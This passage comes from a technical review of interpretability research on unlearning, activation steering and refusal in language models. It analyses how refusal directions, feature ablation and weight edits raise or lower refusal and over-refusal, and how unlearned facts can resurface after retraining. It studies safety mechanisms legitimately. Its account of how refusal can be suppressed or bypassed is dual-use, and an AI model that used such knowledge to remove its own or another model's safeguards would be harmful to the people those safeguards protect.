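4. Separately, unlearn them by updating only a different random 10%.

Lee and colleagues found no reliable difference between step 3 and step 4, although step 3 should do better if information is best changed where it is stored. They measured how much the model forgot against how much it retained over the whole course of unlearning, using four unlearning objectives, two models and five random seeds. Every p-value was above 0.3. A test with five seeds could have missed a small advantage, but the gaps averaged at most 0.018 on scores that mostly lay between 0.4 and 0.65.

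They suspected that the objectives were the cause, since these reward the right output without specifying how the weights should produce it. So they trained each set of vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model from step 1, which had never been trained on the material. The wrong vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as the right ones.

In the same study, three published localization methods did no better than random selection. Lee and colleagues restricted unlearning to the 10% of vectors that each method ranked highest. Using a random 10% instead gave a slightly better trade-off in Llama and a clearly better one in OLMo.

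Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, found that knowing where a fact was stored did not help them choose where to unlearn it. They trained synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B either through the model's own weights or through a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Using a localization score, they could tell the two apart with an accuracy of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance. But as with the layers of GPT-J, one place was better to edit for nearly every fact. Unlearning through the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored. The storage site therefore matched the better site for only 17 facts, about what one would expect if half the facts went into each set of weights.

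### Hidden and erased knowledge

These negative results mostly concern the model's output immediately after the edit. An edit can also hide a fact without removing it, and there is evidence that where the edit is made affects whether this happens.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. In the first, which they call fact lookup, the model processes an athlete's name and some MLP layers add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream. In the second, later components extract that information and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick out components from the extraction stage. Guo and colleagues instead found the lookup layers by training simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the activations, and noting where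 the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

They then taught Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, fine-tuning only the chosen components. The lookup layers, the components chosen by causal tracing and a random selection all had the same number of trainable parameters. Two tests went beyond the original prompt:

- In multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than models edited elsewhere, by over 40 percentage points.
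- After retraining on the true sports of half the edited athletes, models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half. Models edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

This is good evidence that some localizations help, because the random and matched selections rule out the number of parameters as the explanation. It also supports Hase and colleagues, since the sites chosen by output often did no better than updating the whole model. But when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in a given sport to golf, most localizations did about equally well. The retraining result comes from one task, because the facts from CounterFact were too hard to relearn under any localization.

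The result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues. They drew both their correct and incorrect vectors at random from the whole model, so each set included vectors from early and late layers. Guo and colleagues compared different stages of recall. The choice of stage to edit could matter a great deal even if the choice of vectors within that stage makes little difference. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

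Boglioni and colleagues tested this with known storage sites. They trained personal details of invented people into randomly chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then measured how well the changes made by an unlearning method picked out those weights. Suppressing the output did not require finding the storage site. In the smaller model, a method called SimNPO suppressed email addresses nearly as well as one restricted to the correct weights, although its changes were spread almost at random (a score of 0.515, against 0.915 for the restricted method).

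They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten person. The restricted method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers. The methods also used different training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the site. That would require running the restricted method's objective on an equally large random set of weights. The email result is consistent with *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), in which existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors that encoded a concept, while directly ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

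The third line of the argument therefore depends on the purpose of the edit. Edits at many different sites can change an answer. If the change must also survive a new question format or further training, the choice of site probably matters, and causal tracing is a poor way to choose one.

### Installing refusal by deleting rows

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution can guide edits to a model's behaviour. The unit it uses is the neuron row, a single row of a weight matrix, which produces one number in the matrix's output. Setting a row to zero permanently removes its contribution to that output.

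The first experiment tested whether attribution could find rows that matter for language in general. For each method, it compared the model's perplexity after zeroing the 30% of rows ranked lowest with its perplexity after zeroing the 30% ranked highest. A good ranking should give a much lower perplexity in the first case. In Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients gave perplexities of 98 for the lowest-ranked rows and 1.4 million for the highest. Ranking rows by their average activation gave about 140,000 and 930,000, so even the lowest-ranked rows were vital. Yet this ranking hardly changed when computed from 8 text samples instead of 128, which shows that a localization can be highly reproducible and still wrong.

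For refusal, they looked for rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. They used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Attribution estimated how much each row favoured words that begin a compliant reply over words that begin a refusal. The score of row $i$ was

$$S_i = r_i^{\text{harmful}} - r_i^{\text{harmless}} - \lambda\, r_i^{\text{language}} ,$$

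where the first two terms rank the row within its layer by how strongly it promotes compliance on each kind of prompt, and the third ranks its importance for ordinary text. All ranks run from 0 to 1. A row at 0.95 on harmful prompts, 0.30 on harmless ones and 0.40 on ordinary text scores 0.45 when $\lambda = 0.5$. They then zeroed the highest-scoring rows, typically 1–2% of the total for hate and crime.

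The edit was tested on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Refusal of harder harmless prompts rose much more than refusal of the matched ones.

To check whether the choice of rows mattered, they zeroed the same number of random rows at each layer. They ran this control on Llama 3.1 8B with one attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards from the output through each layer.

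| Share of harmful prompts refused | Hate | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Rows chosen by LRP | 81.4% | 92.6% |
| Random rows at the same layers, average of three sets | 27.4% | 26.4% |
| Random rows at the same layers, best of three sets | 38.6% | 36.0% |

The control shows that damage at the right depth is not enough. For hate prompts, though, comparing against the control exaggerates the edit's effect. The unedited model already refused 48.8% of those prompts. Editing the chosen rows raised refusal by about 33 percentage points, while editing random rows lowered it, so the gap between the two was 54 points.

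LRP and integrated gradients could both be used to install refusal, but the top 1% of rows they selected overlapped by only 3–6% in all four models. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.5%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant and that many sets of rows could be used to install it. The small overlap rules out a unique set, but it doesn't show that the model has separate refusal pathways, because two different sets of rows may feed the same later direction, just as many attention heads can.

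### What a successful edit shows

Eswar and colleagues made the model refuse by deleting rows that promoted compliance, which shows that these rows can control refusal. It does not show why the unedited model refuses. That may happen because these rows contribute less on harmful prompts, or because of components that the edit didn't change.

Because layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream, editing a layer can change a behaviour that the layer did not compute. Suppose layer 16 adds 5 to the logit of "Paris", and layer 6 adds nothing to either "Paris" or "Rome". A researcher edits layer 6 so that it adds 8 to "Rome", and the model now answers "Rome". Undoing the edit brings "Paris" back. Ablating layer 6 in the original model would still have left "Paris" ahead by 5, so neither result shows that layer 6 handled the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar for GPT-J,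 where an edit at one layer seems to override what the model gathers at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that this matters for the many studies that check a localization by editing the site it identified, since a successful edit may not be evidence for the localization.

Each claim about a site needs its own control:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
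| These components matter, and not just their depth or number | The same intervention on random components, matched by layer |
| The ranking separates important components from unimportant ones | The same intervention on the lowest-ranked components |
| This is the best place to edit | The same edit, with the same number of parameters, at other sites |
| The edit removed the information | New question formats, and retraining on related facts |
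| The unedited model uses this site | Restoring the site's normal activity in the unedited model, and ablating it there |

The last claim requires restored activity that the model produces by itself. Zeroing a row fails this condition, because the row may never be silent on a real prompt. The random rows show that silencing any row is not enough, but silencing these particular rows could still put the model in a state that no prompt would.

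The six-head experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat came closer because they copied in activations from real harmful requests, although clear refusals required doubling those activations. An equivalent test for the neuron rows would copy their outputs from harmful prompts that the unedited model refuses into harmless prompts, and see whether it refuses those too. Copying outputs from harmless prompts into harmful ones would test whether the model's refusals depend on the rows. Eswar and colleagues say that they did not test necessity. Yet they also say that one attribution method beats another because it better matches where a model "computes refusal", which their experiments cannot establish.

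## What it means for concepts to be entangled

Two concepts are entangled under an intervention if using it to change one also changes the other. For example, an edit meant to make a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. The definition names the intervention because a different one can sometimes change either concept without changing the other.

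### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and co-occurrence

Superposition means that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, and one published set of learned features for it has 16,384. At most 3,584 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some of these features must overlap. But the overlaps may be too small to matter, and two concepts can overlap even when the model has enough dimensions to keep them perpendicular. Superposition makes entanglement more likely, but it doesn't determine whether any particular pair is entangled.

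A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Suppose concept A raises the activations of two neurons, giving the pattern (1, 1), while concept B raises the first and lowers the second, giving (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the patterns are perpendicular, so steering by adding more of A's pattern has no effect on B. Zeroing the first neuron while A is active leaves (0, 1), which is half of A's pattern minus half of B's. A and B are therefore entangled under ablation of that neuron but not under steering. Similarly, ablating a larger component that serves two tasks, such as an attention head, harms both, while editing one of the directions it writes may harm only one.

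Concepts may also occur together in the data. In safety training, harmful requests nearly always appear with refusals, so a classifier for one will be good at detecting the other even if the model represents them separately. Co-occurrence can also mix two concepts in a steering vector. Suppose harm and refusal have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a researcher subtracts the average activation on harmless, answered prompts from the average on harmful, refused ones. If the two groups differ by one unit on each concept, the resulting vector has a cosine of 0.71 with both directions, so steering with it changes both concepts even though their directions are perpendicular.

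### Two directions that overlap

In the simplest model of entanglement, each concept has a direction of length 1, and the concept's level is the dot product of the activation with that direction. Suppose the target concept has direction $a$, another concept has direction $b$, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Adding $5a$ to the activation raises the target's level by 5 and the other concept's level by 5 × 0.6 = 3.

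To avoid the side effect, one can subtract the part of $a$ that lies along $b$ and rescale the rest to length 1:

$$a' = \frac{a - 0.6\,b}{\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2}} = \frac{a - 0.6\,b}{0.8} .$$

Adding 5 units of $a'$ doesn't change the other concept, since $b \cdot a' = (0.6 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0$. It raises the target by 5 × (1 − 0.36)/0.8 = 4. In general, if the cosine is $c$, it raises the target by $5\sqrt{1 - c^2}$.

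| Cosine | Side effect of adding 5 units of $a$ | Target effect of 5 units of $a'$ | Units of $a'$ needed for a target effect of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 1.6 | 16 |

In this model, two concepts can be separated unless their directions coincide, but the push required grows steeply as the directions get closer. At a cosine of 0.95, restoring the full target effect takes a push more than three times as large as the original. Large pushes can move activations outside their normal range, and the language model then produces broken text.

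### Where the linear picture fails

If cosines determined side effects, steering toward A would affect B exactly as steering toward B affects A. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, two Gemma and one Qwen. They steered each model toward about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the replies from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a reliable side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

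Where both behaviours in a pair reliably affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%. A low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

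Even in a linear model, steering concept A can lower concept B while steering B raises A, if later layers read a concept along a different direction from the one researchers add. Suppose A's steering and reading directions are both (1, 0). B's steering direction is (0.6, 0.8), but later layers read B along (−0.6, 0.8). Adding a unit of A's direction changes B by −0.6, while adding a unit of B's direction changes A by +0.6. The cosine between the steering directions is 0.6 in both cases. Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating how an added vector changes as it passes through later layers and comparing the result with a probe for each behaviour. Their method correctly predicted whether a side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68–78% of the cases it flagged.

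A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. In replies without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6–10% of the variation in scores, which suggests that the side effects did not simply reflect which behaviours tend to occur together.

A steering vector can have opposite effects on different inputs, which no fixed angle between directions can capture. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to steer Gemma-3-4B towards correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The vector steered the model towards the correct answer when that answer was already more probable, but towards the wrong answer when that one was. It seems to have strengthened the model's existing leaning.

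Geometry can still help predict how steering toward one concept affects another. *Stories in Space* (2026) mapped a model's beliefs about the emotions and themes of stories and measured how steering toward one concept shifted belief in another. These shifts correlated with the distance between the concepts on the map, at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for themes, so distance accounted for about 42% and 18% of the variation. The study covered only a few hand-picked concepts.

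### One refusal direction or eleven

Refusal is hard to fit into the linear picture. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) claimed that one direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models they studied. To show sufficiency, they added the direction, which made the models refuse harmless instructions. This established that the direction controls refusal, but refusing harmless instructions is also over-refusal.

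In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether different kinds of refusal share this direction. They sorted prompts into eleven categories, including requests for help with crime, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, they used prompts the model should decline and harmless prompts to compute a direction in the usual way at the last token before the reply.

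In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the eleven directions were typically 0.4–0.6. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, since directions computed from different prompts in the same category had cosines of at least 0.95 on average. The directions fell into two clusters, with seven concerning safety and content policy and four concerning requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine of 0.92, while the direction for general safety refusals had a cosine of only 0.13 with the one for incomplete requests. The clusters weren't fully separate, however, since one of the safety directions was closer to the direction for unanswerable requests (0.72) than to the general safety direction (0.66).

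Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. For three of the directions, the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that Gemma refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts it refused.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
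| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

At high strengths, every direction made the model refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob that raises refusal and over-refusal together. This is less true at intermediate strengths. At a strength of 60, the crime direction made the model refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse fewer than half of them. They acknowledge that the directions' effects become nearly identical as the strength gets high.

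The refusal rates before steering are also unclear. Joad and colleagues say that the unsteered models refuse exactly half of each kind of prompt, because they chose the prompts that way. But at strength 10, Gemma refused only 20–29% of the harmless prompts, so either weak steering reduced over-refusal or the starting figure is wrong. They also report that Llama-3-8B, when measured without steering, refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones. Steering at strength 1 along the crime direction raised these rates to 60% and 31%, gains of 16 and 5 points. At strength 2.5, the model refused every prompt. So the two kinds of refusal were only loosely entangled under weak steering but became completely entangled as the steering got stronger.

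The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma attributed all 25 of its test refusals to its own nature or inability to act. When steered along the crime direction, it cited safety or ethics in 88% of cases. The reasons given therefore separate the kinds of refusal fairly well, although refusal counts barely distinguish them. The difference was less clear in Llama, which most often refused on safety grounds when steered along either direction.

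To explain the similar refusal rates, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. At the layer they steered, 893 features appeared in all eleven lists, which they take as evidence that all kinds of refusal share a core. The overlap is probably inflated, because only about 91 features are active at a time at this layer, so each list may include many that barely distinguish the two groups. Steering with just ten features per category provides better evidence, since it again raised refusal and over-refusal together in Gemma, while steering with ten random features had much weaker effects.

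Some of the shared features seemed polysemantic. On the combined data, feature 550 appeared to detect requests for harmful public messages, such as hate speech. On requests beyond the model's abilities, it appeared to detect requests for images or audio. A language model wrote each label from the prompts in that dataset that activated the feature most, so the feature may respond to something the two sets of prompts have in common, perhaps only that the model refuses them.

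### How many directions refusal needs

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions needed to control it reliably. Adding the directions must induce the behaviour, removing them must suppress it, and further directions must bring little improvement. The replies must also remain coherent, because nonsense does not count as refusal.

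In tests of sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, which supports Arditi and colleagues. But different ways of computing that direction gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. A dimensionality of one therefore means that a single direction is enough to control refusal, but it doesn't establish how many such directions there are.

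By contrast, five directions were not enough to reliably control refusal when a prompt instructed the model to refuse every request. In Qwen, removing them changed whether the model refused but also damaged the text it generated. Wang, Miehling and colleagues suggest that the directions may be entangled with more general capabilities. Some of the difference between instructed and safety refusals may come from how they found the directions. They compared harmful and harmless prompts for safety refusals, but whole replies that refused or complied for instructed refusals.

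Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for separate components in Gemma-2-9B. They found one direction that separated harmful requests from ordinary questions and another that separated questions about the model itself, such as its hidden instructions, from ordinary questions. The cosine between the two directions was 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees. With only ten prompts per group and 3,584 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups perfectly, so evidence that these directions matter has to come from interventions.

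For each direction, they set the 250 learned features most associated with it to their average values on the corresponding prompts while the model answered ordinary questions. They also scored how fully the model complied, from 0 to 5.

| Features raised | Ordinary questions refused | Change in compliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 8 of 50 | −1.40 (−2.60 to −0.30) |
| Questions about the model | 7 of 50 | −0.90 (−1.90 to +0.10) |
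| Random features | 0 of 150 | not reported |

The results with random features make it unlikely that the refusals came from general damage, but the effects are modest and the second interval includes zero. Eight refusals in 50 could account for a fall of at most 0.8, but the actual fall was 1.40. Unless the refusal count and the fall come from different sets of prompts, the intervention must have made other answers less helpful too.

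The reasons for refusal differed, as in Joad and colleagues' experiments. When Khindkar and Povarova raised the features for harmful requests, the model refused to explain how to learn Spanish on the grounds that it was potentially dangerous. When they raised the other features, it refused on the grounds that, as a language model, it could not personally learn a language.

They also added the direction for harmful requests on ten questions about the model, which it already tended to refuse. The model kept refusing, but words and phrases about danger or illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13–2.16 for random directions. Part of the rise comes from stock refusal phrases, which their word list also counted. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests had a much smaller effect, raising phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75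 per 100 tokens. The cosine cannot predict this asymmetry in side effects either.

Khindkar and Povarova caution that directions pointing different ways need not be independent under intervention. They take this point from a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, which *Minionese* (2026) also summarizes. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, which they call concept cones, that could all control refusal. They concluded that identifying distinct mechanisms requires accounting for nonlinear effects.

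### Harm and refusal at different sites

The experiments so far mostly compared kinds of refusal. A model could also represent the judgement that a request is harmful separately from the decision to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama-2-7B-chat and two other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Because harm and refusal usually occur together, the paper examined harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

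They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed text between the request and the reply. At the end of the request, the exceptions were mostly closer to other requests of the same harmfulness. At the end of the fixed text, they were mostly closer to other requests that had received the same response. In Llama-2, this pattern appeared only in the later layers.

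Steering also distinguished harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to something like "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No". The first result is good evidence for a separate representation of harm, because a direction that merely promoted refusal would have favoured "No". The second is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction may leave the judgement of harm unchanged, or it may promote "No" so strongly that it hides any change in the judgement.

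Without an added question, steering along the harmfulness direction also made models refuse. Refusal presumably depends on the judgement of harm, so raising that judgement will also raise refusal, even if their representations do not overlap. The two are then entangled under an intervention on harm, and removing any geometric overlap between their directions would not separate them.

This dependence can be useful. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and major Indian languages. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many alternative MLP blocks and send each token through only a few. The model often complied in an Indian language with harmful requests that it would refuse in English. A failure to recognize harm did not seem to be the cause, because the model's harm direction in the middle layers was nearly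 the same in all six languages tested, with cosines of about 0.9 or higher.

Kompella and Mahajan added this harm direction at layer 10 at every step of generation, using prompts in Indian languages that the model had answered. The model now refused 65% of the malicious requests (95% interval 50–78%) but only 4% of the benign ones (1–13%). A random direction of the same size had an effect in about 13% of cases. Steering toward refusal therefore doesn't always cause over-refusal at a similar rate. This is compatible with Joad and colleagues' results, which come from the last position before the reply. They left earlier positions to future work.

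One possible explanation is that the model refuses when its estimate of harm reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and the model rates a malicious request it wrongly answered at 7 and a benign one at 2. Steering that adds 4 raises these to 11 and 6, so the model refuses only the malicious request. Adding 9 makes it refuse both. The same reasoning might explain why Gemma refused few harmless prompts at strength 10 and nearly all of them at strength 100. On this account, steering is selective because the model already rates malicious requests as more harmful than benign ones, and it stops being selective once it raises the benign ones to the threshold.

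Kompella and Mahajan also computed a refusal direction from the difference between refused and answered requests at a later point. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. It separated the two groups cleanly, but steering with it produced refusal in at most one of five attempts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well it steered. A direction can separate cases because it reflects a decision made elsewhere, and changing the direction may then have no effect on that decision.

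Five attempts are too few to be sure, because one success in five gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 62%, which overlaps with the interval for the harm direction. The harm direction's effect is also uncertain, since another run at the same layer and strength gave 80% instead of 65%. In that run, which compared several layers, the model refused in 93% of malicious cases at layer 8 and only 29% at layer 14. The layer clearly affects how well steering works, but Kompella and Mahajan report the effect on benign prompts only for layer 10.

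Intervening at a late site can also work. In Sarvam-30B's last layer, the attention heads' combined effect was to reduce refusal. Halving their output made the model refuse 54% of the malicious requests it had previously answered and only 1 of 35 benign ones, and raised perplexity by 9%. Doubling the output of the same layer's MLP experts, which promote refusal, more than doubled perplexity and degraded the text. Refusal was therefore much more entangled with fluency under the second intervention than under the first. A claim that two concepts are entangled needs to specify the site, the intervention and its strength, since a result for one combination may not hold for another.

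### Whether the concepts are separable at all

Researchers disagree about whether refusal is a distinct concept in these models or a by-product of several others. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a post about experiments on models with around 9 billion parameters, leans towards the second view, arguing that training fuses refusal with helpfulness and safety. It cites a study that found that the training data entangle helpfulness with harmlessness, so that reward functions score a refusal as both helpful and harmless, though a human would find it useless. The post also notes that categories of harm are poorly defined, which makes it hard to say what the components of refusal would be.

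The post also reports evidence for the opposite view from its own experiments, which found two almost perpendicular directions that control refusal for two kinds of request. But it says this can't establish that they have different causes, and it describes the experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal as more convincing.

An intervention that changes one concept and leaves the other alone shows that the two are separable under that intervention. Showing that they are inseparable would require ruling out every possible intervention, and a failed attempt rules out only one. At least for harm and refusal, the results from Zhao and colleagues and from Sarvam-30B are therefore stronger evidence than the many cases in which refusal and over-refusal rise together. The argument from training data explains why a model might have learned the concepts together, but it is not evidence about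 how the trained model represents them.

The question is much more open for helpfulness. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering toward detecting harmful intent reliably changed only 9 other behaviours, compared with 36 for steering toward initiative. This suggests that a model's handling of harm can change without altering most of its other behaviour. Kompella and Mahajan counted how often their harm steering made the model refuse benign prompts, but a model can also answer such prompts badly, and they did not measure the steering's effect on fluency.

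## How selectivity is measured and lost

An intervention's selectivity is its effect on the target compared with its effect on everything else. The harm steering in Sarvam-30B was selective between malicious and benign requests, but a method can look selective just because nobody measured what else it damaged.

### Why necessity and sufficiency are not enough

Suppose a model needs component P for every task, because P turns words into a form that later components can use. It also needs A to add numbers and N to pick out names. The circuit {P, A} is then sufficient and necessary for addition, and {P, N} is sufficient and necessary for the John-and-Mary task. But ablating {P, A} also stops the model from picking out names, because N no longer gets the input it needs from P.

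Both tests miss this because they measure only the task the researcher used to find the circuit. Adding a random control doesn't reveal it either. If ablating P takes accuracy on addition from 90% to 0%, and ablating a random component takes it to 85%, P has a necessity of 0.94. P would score about as high for names, spelling or refusal. The control rules out that any damage of this size would have the same effect, but not that P serves every task.

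### Matched operating points

How selective an intervention looks also depends on its strength. An operating point is the pair of target effect and side effect at one strength, and published comparisons often compare methods at quite different operating points. Here are two hypothetical methods for making a model refuse harmful requests.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
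|---|---|---|
| Method X, original strength | 92% | 30% |
| Method Y, original strength | 80% | 10% |
| Method Y, turned up | 92% | 18% |
| Method X, turned down | 80% | 19% |

At the original strengths, X seems better at stopping harmful requests, but only because it refuses more requests of both kinds. When both methods refuse 92% of harmful requests, Y refuses far fewer harmless ones, and the same is true at 80%. It is worth comparing them at more than one refusal rate because the more selective method could differ from one rate to another.

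*OPIUM* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the side effects of steering, tested Qwen2.5-7B on both 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones from an over-refusal test.

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.50% | 56.29% |
| Standard refusal vector | 14.06% | 38.36% |
| OPIUM | 27.50% | 61.32% |

The standard vector prevents many more harmful answers than OPIUM but also loses many more harmless ones. If its effects grew in proportion to its strength, using it at about 27% strength would match OPIUM's 5-point reduction in harmful answers and leave about 51% of harmless requests fully answered, 10 points fewer than OPIUM. But the effects of steering are often not proportional to strength, so confirming this estimate would require running the weaker vector. The figures also don't show whether OPIUM could reduce harmful answers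 to 14%, or how many harmless requests it would still fully answer if it did.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits the weights of a circuit to install refusal, handles this better. It tunes every method on separate harmful prompts until their refusal rates fall in a comparable range, then measures over-refusal without further tuning. One of the methods edits the same family of MLP matrices without using EAP-IG to choose where, which isolates the value of the localization. The refusal rates are still not matched exactly, and a difference of a few points in harmful refusal can matter a lot where over-refusal is rising steeply.

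Comparing directions at the same refusal rate for harmful prompts, rather than at the same strength, can reverse their selectivity ranking. Joad and colleagues measure selectivity at a given strength as the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B at strength 30, this was 54 points for the direction for incomplete requests (92% against 38%) and 32 points for the crime direction (98% against 66%). But the direction for incomplete requests did not reach 98% until strength 100, when the model also refused 88% of harmless prompts, a gap of only 10 points. The crime direction is therefore more selective when both are compared at 98%. This reversal is uncertain, because with 100 prompts of each kind, the difference between 92% and 98% is only six prompts.

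### Six tasks in five models

Testing whether a circuit is selective requires ablating it and testing the model on other tasks. Li and Subramani did this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and easier and harder sets of science exam questions.

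1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, score every component with EAP-IG. Separately, score them with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Keep the top 10% of components as the circuit for that example.
3. Form the task's circuit from the components that appear in at least half of the example circuits.
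4. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples of each task.

They repeated the procedure first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, then with individual MLP neurons. They also varied both cutoffs.

A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task. Li and Subramani measure this as reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 20 components and 18 are in the task's circuit, its share is 90%.

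Their measure of selectivity is the specificity gap. If $D_A(B)$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, then

$$\text{gap}_A = D_A(A) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} D_A(B) .$$

For example, suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points. If ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 60 points. If the average is 79 points, the gap is 1 point, and the addition circuit is barely more important to addition than the others are on average.

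| Units and method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were thus consistent but not selective, and the reverse was true of neuron circuits. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Mean ablation gave much the same pattern as zero ablation.

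### How much circuit size explains

The size of the circuits explains part of the result for heads and MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. For addition, nearly all of these were MLP blocks, and for every other task at least 20 were, on average. Circuits that each include most of the same 26 blocks are bound to overlap. Zeroing that many blocks would presumably ruin performance on any task. Once accuracy could fall no further, no circuit could do more damage than another, so the gap would be close to zero whatever the circuits had captured.

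The same numbers are a reason to doubt the necessity scores. If the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, only two are left for a random control that should have 24. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 blocks, which leaves none. The control can't have been fully matched in these cases, so the average necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads. The specificity gap is unaffected because it doesn't use the control.

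A further experiment suggests that size doesn't fully explain the result. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in every example's circuit. For each pair of tasks, they then separated the components shared by both circuits from those found in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task generally damaged the other tasks at least as much as that task. These sets were smaller, so it is harder to attribute the result to accuracy having fallen as low as it could.

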